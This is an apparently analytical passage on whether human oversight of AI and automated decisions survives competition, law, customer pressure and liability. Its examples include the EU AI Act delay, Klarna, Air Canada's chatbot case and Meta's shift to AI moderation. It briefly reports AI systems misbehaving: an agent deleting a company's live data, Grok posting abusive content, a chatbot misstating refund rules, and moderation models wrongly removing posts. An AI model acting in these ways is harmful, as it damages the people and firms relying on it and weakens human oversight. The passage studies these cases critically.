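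AI companies face intense competition and few rules on internal oversight. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), their staff review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have made a first pass. The volume of work pushes reviewers to approve it without proper scrutiny or to hand the review to more agents. The competition view predicts this, but a company without rivals could have just as much work to review. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure more directly to shorter governance timelines, but it concerns ethics processes, not checks on individual decisions.

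The strongest evidence against this view would be a competitive, lightly regulated sector where firms kept paying for human checks for years after capable software arrived, without losing customers to cheaper rivals. Firms bringing reviewers back without a new rule would also count against it. Human oversight surviving in a regulated sector would not refute the claim about unregulated firms. But if governments kept or tightened an expensive oversight requirement while competitors abroad operated safely without one, that would count against the claim that competition also weakens regulation.

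Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". This view is compatible with any outcome unless someone specifies when the pressure is expected to end human oversight.

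## The view that law decides whether the human stays

Competitive pressure can remove a human check only where the law leaves that check optional. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that law already strongly affects whether people remain in automated systems, often through rules written for other purposes. They count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as a human in the loop, even someone who can't affect the result, so some of their examples involve only nominal oversight.

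### How law keeps people in and pushes them out

Some old rules require a person because their drafters assumed only a person could do the job. The 1949 and 1968 road traffic conventions require every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it, which may rule out a car with nobody at the wheel. Licensing rules for prescriptions also keep a person involved unless a state makes an exception, as Utah did.

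Other laws reward a firm for including a person. Under the American 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises a health professional generally doesn't count as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. This saves the developer the cost of getting it through the Food and Drug Administration. The team behind Sepsis Watch, Duke University's system for warning of sepsis, worked with regulators to make sure it qualified. But the exemption depends on the developer intending to make that review possible, and no doctor has to actually do it. A firm therefore has a reason to include a doctor even if she catches few errors.

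Public agencies may add a person to an automated process to protect its decisions in court. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that software used to evaluate them violated their right to due process, because they couldn't find out how it reached its scores. Crootof and colleagues think such challenges are harder to win when a person takes part in the decision.

Law can also discourage companies and professionals from relying on human judgment. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because involving a person could oblige it to analyse whether each clip is fair use. In medicine, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau have warned that once software outperforms doctors, deferring to it could become the legal standard of care. Overriding the software would then expose a doctor to a malpractice claim, so doctors might stop using their own judgment even if they kept their jobs.

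Where the law does not require a human, other motives determine whether one stays. YouTube removed more than 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, and software had flagged over 90% of them. Software also completes the vast majority of stock trades, at speeds no person could match. Crootof and colleagues regard the lack of a legal requirement for human involvement in trading as a policy choice, since the Securities and Exchange Commission could require a person to approve every trade.

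If the law's silence counts as a decision, though, the legal view can explain any outcome. The law allows a trading firm to do without people, but the firm wants to because of speed. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that markets and social norms matter too. Evidence could refute a narrower claim, that among firms with the same technology and costs, those under a legal requirement keep people and the others drop them. The examples make this plausible but don't test it, because they come from different industries with different costs.

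### The MABA-MABA trap

Even a law that requires a person to oversee a system may achieve little. Rule-makers often assume that adding a person to software will combine the software's speed and consistency with the person's ability to cope with surprises. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", which go back to Paul Fitts's 1951 work on air traffic control. The combination may instead have the weaknesses of both, plus new ones that come from handing control back and forth.

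Self-driving software, for example, may follow a curving road very well but fail to recognise debris. If a rule made it hand control to the driver whenever it met debris, a driver who had not been watching might have too little time to react, because a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres in a second. American safety regulators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash. Liability law can encourage such late handovers, because they make it more likely that the driver will bear the blame instead of the manufacturer.

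In 1979, human operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant mistakenly uncovered the reactor core, and it partially melted down. Their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water still covered the core. A rule requiring more operators would probably not have helped, since they would have read the same instruments.

Crootof and colleagues want rule-makers to decide what the person's role is, and then to regulate the person and the machine as one system. If drivers are there to deal with debris, a rule could require alerts that give them enough time to assess the road before they take over. A 2022 Colorado law on facial recognition partly follows this approach. When a government agency uses the technology to make decisions with legal effects, trained people with the authority to change those decisions must review them. The law sets no minimum share of errors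 that reviewers must catch, so an agency could comply even if its reviewers caught hardly any.

### When the overseer protects the company

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that people harmed by unsafe AI products in the United States have very few legal remedies. Companies use contracts to limit their liability, disclaim warranties and shift costs to their customers. When a human oversees the system, companies can also defend themselves by arguing that the overseer should have prevented the harm.

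The overseer is often the customer. Suppose a court finds that a product did $100,000 of harm to its user, who was 20% at fault for not noticing the malfunction. Most American states would reduce the damages to $80,000. In the minority that apply contributory negligence, the user would get nothing. A company that makes customers supervise its product gets human oversight for free and pays less in damages when they miss a malfunction. Tschider objects that these customers can't understand the AI they are supposed to supervise, and may trust it too much. A rule that only required a human in the loop would allow this arrangement.

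Tschider proposes a statute that shifts liability from the humans in the loop to the humans outside it, who choose the data and who design and test the system. The company would then pay for more of the harm, so every effective precaution would be worth more to it. But the statute might not keep reviewers in place. If better testing prevented more harm per dollar than a reviewer did, the company would have good reason to spend the money on testing, and its customers could be safer with less human oversight.

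### Naming a person or setting a result

Suppose ten firms sell prescription renewals, and each could save $10 per renewal by dropping the doctor's check. If the law requires a doctor to approve every renewal, all ten firms pay the $10 and can pass it on to patients without losing them to a cheaper rival.

Such a rule works only if the authorities enforce it and it covers every firm that patients could turn to, including foreign ones. It also doesn't stop firms from competing by shortening the checks. At $200 an hour, a three-minute check costs $10 and a 20-second one costs $1.11, so the firm whose doctors rush the most can still undercut the rest by almost $9 per check.

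A rule that requires only a certain level of safety gives firms a reason to prove they don't need the doctor. If renewals must be at least as safe as they were with her, the first firm to show that its software meets that standard saves $10 on each renewal. Its rivals then have to produce the same proof or lose customers, so one firm after another drops the doctor.

How long that takes depends on how common the errors are. To show with 95% confidence that software makes fewer than one error in 1,000 renewals, a firm needs about 3,000 consecutive error-free renewals. Showing with the same confidence that it causes fewer than one disaster in ten million renewals takes about 30 million without a disaster. Under a rule of this kind, people should stay longest where the worst failures are very rare.

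A rule that requires a doctor keeps her involved even after the proof exists. If the software made one error in 100,000 renewals, with the same $20,000 of harm per error as before, a doctor who caught 70% of the errors would prevent an average of 14 cents of harm per renewal, at a cost of $10. Patients and firms would both have reason to want the rule changed. Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned human involvement, although the law professor Orly Lobel has proposed such bans for cases where a person would add error or bias.

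The main objection to the legal view is that such rules weaken under pressure from the firms that pay to comply with them, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. If this usually happens, law only determines how quickly competition removes the human.

### The EU's delay

The EU's AI Act is a recent test of this objection. Its duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, include human oversight under Article 14 and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

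Both governments and companies had asked for a delay. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They wanted time to comply and simpler rules, and they complained that the rules endangered industries' ability to deploy AI "at the scale required by global competition" (The Star, 2025, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*). The request covered the high-risk duties as a group and those for general-purpose models, and Kroet's report doesn't mention human oversight.

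The Commission at first resisted a general grace period, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that month. But by November it had proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available, with a delay of at most 16 months, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE cited missing standards and guidance, but also hoped that lawmakers would use the pause to reconsider whether the Act worked in practice.

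The final law replaced the Commission's conditional start with fixed dates. The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date could have greatly increased compliance costs. These reasons are serious because Article 14 requires effective oversight without specifying exactly how to design for it, and a company that guesses wrong may have to redesign its product. But the companies that cited global competition in asking for a two-year delay got 16 months for Annex III. This supports the objection to some extent, though it can't show whether the delay would have happened without their pressure.

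The EU did not simply give in to industry, however. It kept the duty of human oversight in the Act, and the same amending law banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. But the amendment also weakened an existing duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", without guaranteeing any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, is therefore too generous when it says that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

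One less noticed part of the amendment could matter more for human oversight than the dates. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the design requirements that a rival launched in January 2028 would have to meet. The later firm would then have higher costs, which is the disadvantage a common rule is supposed to prevent. Frequent redesigns would limit the earlier firm's advantage, since a significant change brings the system under the full rules.

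The amendment also lets the Commission limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, for AI in some regulated products where product law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This could replace the requirement for human oversight with a requirement for a level of protection, unless the Commission decides that equivalent protection must include human oversight.

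Bauer argues that until the duties apply, if anything determines whether a company's human fallback is real, it will be contracts. December 2027 will be a better test of the objection than August 2026 was. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, late standards won't explain the delay.

### Rules that became stricter

Requirements for human oversight have also grown. Crootof and colleagues point out that in the 2021 draft of the AI Act, only the preamble said that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. After three years of negotiation, the final Act made this a binding duty in Article 26. American states have passed laws that require people to make certain decisions in health insurance and therapy.

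By 2022, Ben Green had counted more than 40 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. These show that lawmakers are willing to require oversight, but they are weak evidence that such requirements survive competition. A police force that has to review its facial recognition matches may resent the expense, but it has no competitors to undercut it. Health insurers do compete on price, so the laws that bind them are a harder test of whether oversight requirements last.

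## Whether customers and liability keep the human without a rule

No law requires an online shop to have a person check its chatbot's replies. The shop may pay someone to do it anyway if bad replies lose it customers or get it sued. The third explanation for human oversight depends on how often those motives outweigh the cost of checking.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of AI far more advanced than today's, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. They expect market forces to produce most of this control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They think regulation should strengthen these incentives and fill the gaps they leave.

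Like Kulveit and colleagues, however, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that human review of each decision can survive competition in most settings. Where it does survive, they expect reviewers to approve decisions with little scrutiny. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues on what replaces the reviewer, expecting firms to use monitoring, periodic audits and techniques from safety engineering. For example, a circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a preset limit, and other software can pass uncertain cases to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could therefore come true even if nobody looks at most individual decisions.

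They also expect firms to extend a system's authority in steps. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. This is plausible when early mistakes are as visible as a theft, but a system can also pass every small test and then fail in a situation none of them covered.

### Harm that people can trace

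Markets don't always reward safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list many industries where competition once made safety worse, including American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories. Companies could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents, and customers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, competition stopped having this effect once regulation made companies bear the cost themselves. In terms of the earlier inequality, the market keeps a check only if *s*, the firm's share of the harm, is large enough.

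They contrast transport with social media. After a crash, the harm is relatively easy to connect to a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. People blame social media feeds for many social problems, but researchers still dispute what the feeds cause, so a platform loses little by neglecting safety. Meanwhile, competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms.

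Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from transport compares four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo had the best safety record and led the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse records and failed. Tesla's outcome was still open. They think safety caused much of the difference, but they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which is an effect of regulation. Waymo's success is also a problem for the third explanation, because although the market may have rewarded its safety, its robotaxis carry passengers without a driver.

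How easily people can trace harm also changes over time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people didn't regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Transport has had more than a century to develop standards and expectations. Customers and courts can punish a careless firm partly because earlier rules made carelessness easier to see.

### The 2026 restatement and its critics

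Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, puts more weight on reliability. Suppose two AI agents have the same accuracy score, 70%. The first always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can automate those and give the rest to people. The second has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so someone has to check all of them.

He and his colleagues measured accuracy and reliability in models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks that, for now, an agent can have at most two of these three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people. He adds that many companies that rushed to automate are discovering the limits, the costs and even legal liabilities, for instance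 after an agent deletes a company's live data.

Narayanan doesn't say how many companies have had this experience. His argument is also explicitly about the present, and he hopes better reliability will make automation easier. If it does, companies will have less of a market reason to keep people.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that even fields with few regulatory barriers won't see mass layoffs once AI passes some threshold of capability. They say AI speeds up the middle of a job but doesn't speed up deciding what to do or delivering the result. Employment is only indirect evidence about oversight, because a company can keep all its engineers while each reads less of the code.

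Regulation may also fail to fill the gaps. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking", which they blame on accumulated veto points and procedure. Their account identifies nothing that would keep a human overseeing the system when customers can't trace the harm and the legislature can't act.

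The forecasters at AI Futures Project expect much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Their paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the two look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying prediction software, when the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse for hours after an untested update. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

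Everyone knew whose chatbot it was, so the case suggests that traceable harm isn't enough to make a company keep human oversight unless the company also loses something from it. AI Futures Project also points out that many people use chatbots at work without their employer's approval. If doctors use ChatGPT this way, their hospital never weighs the costs.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a response on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that error-prone AI makes no business sense. An AI company in a race may gain more from releasing a model early than it loses from the model's mistakes. This seems right about developers, which are competing to lead the industry, but a bank that uses the same model to answer customers' questions is not competing for that lead.

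### Klarna and other call centres

Customer service is a good test of the market explanation because few laws have required a human there, firms are keen to cut its cost, and customers notice when it is bad.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, resolved requests in under two minutes instead of 11, and satisfied customers as well as human agents did. The company expected it to add $40 million to the year's profit, or about $1.45 per conversation if the volume held steady.

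In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. The new scheme started with a handful of remote workers and Klarna kept its AI assistant, though newspapers widely reported the change as a reversal. That November, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

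These figures all come from Klarna itself. Judging by them, customers' dissatisfaction seems to have been strong enough to keep a person available on request, but not to bring one back for every conversation. Customers could already ask for a human agent in 2024, so the main change was how much Klarna was willing to spend on that option.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia fully reversed a planned job cut. In July 2025 it said it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and admitted that the jobs were not redundant. The bank needed the staff because customers kept calling, but it admitted this under pressure from the union, which had a case before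 the national workplace tribunal.

Other cuts have lasted longer. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said around the start of September 2025 that he had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 and that AI agents were handling about half of customer conversations. Salesforce sells such agents, so it benefits from saying that they work. But its customers are mostly businesses with large contracts, so poor support should be expensive.

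The reversals and cuts don't show what is typical, because reporters are drawn to embarrassing retreats and dramatic cuts. In a broader survey of customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner in October 2025, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. Most of the others might have kept people because customers wanted them, because the software wasn't good enough, or because the number of enquiries was growing. If the software improved, only customers' preference for people would remain a reason to keep them.

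### The airline that blamed its chatbot

A customer service chatbot can also create legal liability. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page of the same website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

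In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. That rules out the defence that worries Tschider, in which a company blames the customer for failing to supervise its product.

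Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 (about US$600) with interest and fees. One such award in about every 400 conversations would cancel a saving of $1.45 per conversation. But very few people go to a tribunal over a sum like this. If the chatbot misled one customer in 1,000 and one in 100 of those customers won $600, the expected cost would be 0.6 cents per conversation, too little for any firm to hire a person to read every reply.

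Air Canada would also have been liable if a human agent had given Moffatt the same wrong answer. Liability therefore gives a firm a reason to prefer whichever makes fewer expensive mistakes, the human agent or the chatbot. The airline could have avoided this mistake by correcting the chatbot's answer on bereavement fares, without adding a reviewer. The ruling drew attention around the world, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts.

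### What customers say and what they do

Customers say they want to deal with people. In a December 2023 Gartner survey of 5,728 customers, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person, and 53% of customers said they would consider switching to a competitor if they learned that a company was going to use AI for customer service.

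Considering a move is easier than making one, however, since changing banks takes an afternoon and may mean a worse interest rate. Customers also tend to choose a company before they need its help, when they can see the price but not the quality of the call centre. Some firms do sell human attention separately; for example, some banks give their wealthiest clients a personal adviser. Some clients of law firms also ask for assurances about how lawyers use AI. But most customers never see a separate price for human service, so *w*, the extra they would pay for it, is hard to measure.

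*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that measured actual purchases during sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Customers who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those called by proficient salespeople and four times as often as those called by inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%.

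The customers acted on their preference for people only when they knew they were dealing with software, so a firm that can hide its software has little reason to worry about that preference. The experiment predates today's language models. It also concerns unsolicited sales calls, which people are happy to end, whereas someone calling about a blocked bank card can't hang up so easily.

Customers' preference for a human may also fade as they get used to automation. Lift operators are the usual example. Passengers could work some lifts themselves by about 1900, but operators remained common for another half-century. The architectural historian Lee Gray told NPR in 2015 that people would step into a lift without an operator and walk straight out again.

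But distrust was probably only part of the reason. Operators and dispatchers in tall office buildings also coordinated several cars through the morning rush, and Otis didn't install a fully automatic system for that until 1950. Unions defended the jobs too. The lift is therefore weak evidence that customers can keep a human in place for decades after the technical need has gone, and better evidence that they eventually stop asking for one.

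### Laws that guarantee a person on the line

Several governments have decided that customers' wishes aren't enough to ensure they can speak to a person, and that a law is needed. In December 2025 Spain adopted a customer service law that covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. These companies can't make automated systems the only way to reach them, and they must connect callers to a person on request. They have a year to adapt, so it is too early to know how much the law changes.

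The European Union has created a narrower right for people who buy financial services online. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which applies from June 2026, they can ask for human intervention when the seller uses tools such as chatbots or automated advice. They can do so before the contract is concluded and, in justified cases, afterwards.

American efforts have made less progress. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not issued one when the administration changed. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request.

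These measures suggest that many companies weren't offering what their customers wanted. They don't prove that the market failed, because a right to a human is popular with voters who may not realise they would pay for it through higher prices. The American bill is also openly intended to keep jobs in the country.

All these laws guarantee access to a person when a customer asks, which is the lowest level of oversight, but none requires anyone to check what the chatbot tells customers who don't ask. Moffatt had no reason to ask for a person, since the chatbot's answer seemed correct.

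### What insurers exclude

Insurers could give firms a reason to keep human checks by charging less for supervised AI, as Htin hopes, but their first widespread response was to refuse to cover AI at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A general liability policy with the broadest of these exclusions doesn't cover injury or damage arising from generative AI, even if a person reviewed the output. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an even broader exclusion for policies covering directors' liability and professional errors.

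An exclusion of this kind gives no discount for a human reviewer, but it still makes a check that works more valuable to the firm. The firm must pay all of a large loss itself, up to the point of bankruptcy, instead of passing most of it to an insurer.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when a chatbot or other AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time fell to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims. The insurer examines the software before covering it, mainly to see how often it fails.

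A firm could lower its expected losses under such a policy by adding a human reviewer or by buying better software. Once the software's record is good enough, insurance may even make it easier to remove the reviewer, because customers or regulators who worry about errors can see that someone will pay for them. In Utah's prescription pilot, for instance, the company's AI has its own malpractice insurance.

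## Consumer platforms and software

Few laws require social media companies or software developers to have people check individual decisions. On the competition view, human checks should therefore disappear from these businesses sooner than from most industries. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is unusually well documented because leaked documents and staff interviews have revealed much of what it planned.

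### Meta's product reviews

Until 2025, risk assessors had to approve any change to Meta's apps before it reached users. People did almost all of this work, checking, for example, whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. At the end of May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR revealed Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of the assessments. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes the new process, drawing on internal documents. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

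Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit those that no person had assessed. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. If the plan works as Meta describes, most projects will move from review of each decision to review after the fact.

At Meta, the people most involved before a product launches are now the ones who want to launch it. Zvika Krieger, the company's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. Meta does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

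A legal duty to review products did not prevent any of this. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has supervised Meta since a 2012 agreement about users' personal information, and current and former employees told NPR that Meta's privacy reviews exist because of that agreement. In 2019, the FTC fined Meta $5 billion and required a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch. But an order to carry out a review doesn't necessarily require a person to do it. The FTC could still object that a questionnaire and an instant answer fall short of what it ordered, so Meta was taking some legal risk.

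### From contractors to language models

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies, such as Accenture, whose staff review posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The change would take "the next few years". Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta didn't say how many of its thousands of contractors it would cut.

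Meta said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only after the technology had consistently outperformed its existing systems in all its tests. People would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and decide when to inform the police.

The Financial Times reported that by late June large language models had taken over half the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine out of ten for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* both summarise the story, but The Decoder says the models had already taken over half the requests in 2025. If that is right, much of the switch happened before Meta published its conditions for making it.

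On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who said that some moderation teams had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a detailed Romanian account of the interviews, describes one employee who tried to take a problem to a moderation team and found that the team no longer existed. The employees said Meta was cutting its full-time specialists in difficult cases as well as its cheaper contractors.

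This is roughly what the competition view predicts for a lightly regulated firm that bears little of the harm from its errors, like the platform in the earlier example that drops a ten-cent check. But competitors may not have forced Meta to do it. Facebook is free, so a rival can't win its users with a lower price. Allyn and Bond cite growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as a reason for faster product reviews, but for moderation, the Financial Times' informants said Meta wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies this and says the aim is better quality. A very profitable company could have afforded to keep its reviewers, so the pressure seems to have come at least partly from its own budget.

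### Can mistakes fall and wrongful removals rise?

Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10% more real violations, based on internal tests. Infobae points out that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody outside the company has verified the results. Meta also says its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

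The employees told the Guardian that the software often removes harmless posts, especially in languages other than English, and that its speed spreads each mistake further. Both sides could be right, because software that makes fewer mistakes per decision can still make more in total if it makes more decisions. Suppose reviewers get 50,000 of a million decisions wrong. Software that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision would get 43,500 wrong per million, but if it made two million decisions in the same time, it would get 87,000 wrong, and users would see many more wrongful removals. The total rises once the software makes about 15% more decisions than people did.

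An average can also hide the errors that matter most. A hundred tired reviewers will make different mistakes about different posts, but one model may make the same mistake about every post that uses a certain word. Employees think these repeated mistakes help explain why dozens of accounts sometimes disappear within a few days.

The main count of such cases comes from Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship. It recorded 210 cases on Meta's platforms in 2025. Several reports, following the Guardian, compare this with 657 in the first half of 2026, but according to Infobae that figure covers all platforms, and 514 of those cases (78%) were on Meta's. Infobae took the breakdown from the website Tech Times, but it fits with taz's *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen*, which reported in October that the group had logged more than 500 cases in 2026, over twice as many as in all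 of 2025. It is therefore fairer to compare 514 with 210.

That is still nearly five times as many cases per month. But people may report more cases as an organisation becomes better known, and a documented case isn't necessarily a mistake or the work of AI. In Brazil, where supporters of President Lula lost accounts around the presidential run-off, Meta said most removals complied with court orders or electoral rules. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's decisions, did criticise the company for removing posts about the Brazilian election and the American "No Kings" protests. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

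Moderation at Meta wasn't working well before the change either. In 2023 the company wouldn't tell Axios how many user reports it handled without human review (*Facebook's content-review black hole*, 2023). The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals to Meta for users whose cases dated from 2021 to 2025, and nearly half received no reply (Hamit, *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*, 2026).

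Meta also left up much of what its critics wanted removed. Researchers from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19 of them, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), and in 20 cases said it lacked the capacity to review the report. These tests, which took place before the March announcement, suggest that Meta already had too few people to check everything, and that software able to process every report could be an improvement. A fair test of the new models would compare them with both the service users actually got and a careful reviewer.

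### Finding a person to complain to

In June 2026, in its first case about a disabled account, the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's decision but criticised how the company had reached it. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. According to the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta reviewed these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, an option that users without such contacts would not have had.

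The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case. Most came from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong, and many said that both the decision and the appeal seemed automatic. These comments aren't a representative sample, and users can't see who or what decided their case. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, a commentary on the decision, Board member Michael McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons, but he also finds "systematic unfairness" in the process.

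The Board set out principles for all platforms, including telling users what part automation played and prioritizing human review in borderline cases. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, so Meta didn't have to respond.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision. A platform may let software remove a post, but it must decide the user's complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt.

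How much a person must contribute is uncertain, for much the same reason as under the GDPR. A reviewer who reads the post and the complaint clearly satisfies the rule. A manager who watches statistics while software rejects thousands of complaints might be "supervising" the software, but it would be hard to argue that each decision was based on anything but automated means.

Meta's practice is hard to establish. According to its March statement, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but taz reports that Meta says it reviews appeals automatically. Software might handle a first stage and pass some cases to people. If it rejected complaints from EU users without anyone looking at them, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 20.

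Instagram suspended two German creators, with about 390,000 and 820,000 followers, and told them on appeal that they wouldn't get their accounts back. Meta later restored both after public pressure and further objections. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, argues that a first suspension may be an error but that a refusal to restore the account shows intent. That inference holds only if a person decided the appeal. If software handled the appeal too, it may have repeated its own mistake. Pinsof and York (2026), in *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, also found that some users recovered their accounts only after press attention or with help from a contact inside Meta.

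In theory, platforms have a strong financial reason to obey the Act, because the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for a company with Meta's revenue of roughly $200 billion. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the rules on complaints, because users couldn't explain their side or attach evidence. Without an explanation from the user, a human reviewer may have little more information than the software had.

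Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with platforms in 65% of cases about content removed under restricted-goods rules (*Transparency Report*, 2026). That rate covers only the removals that people chose to contest. In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms didn't hand over the content that reviewers needed, so the reviewers, though independent and qualified, couldn't judge whether the suspension was right.

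### One company under two legal systems

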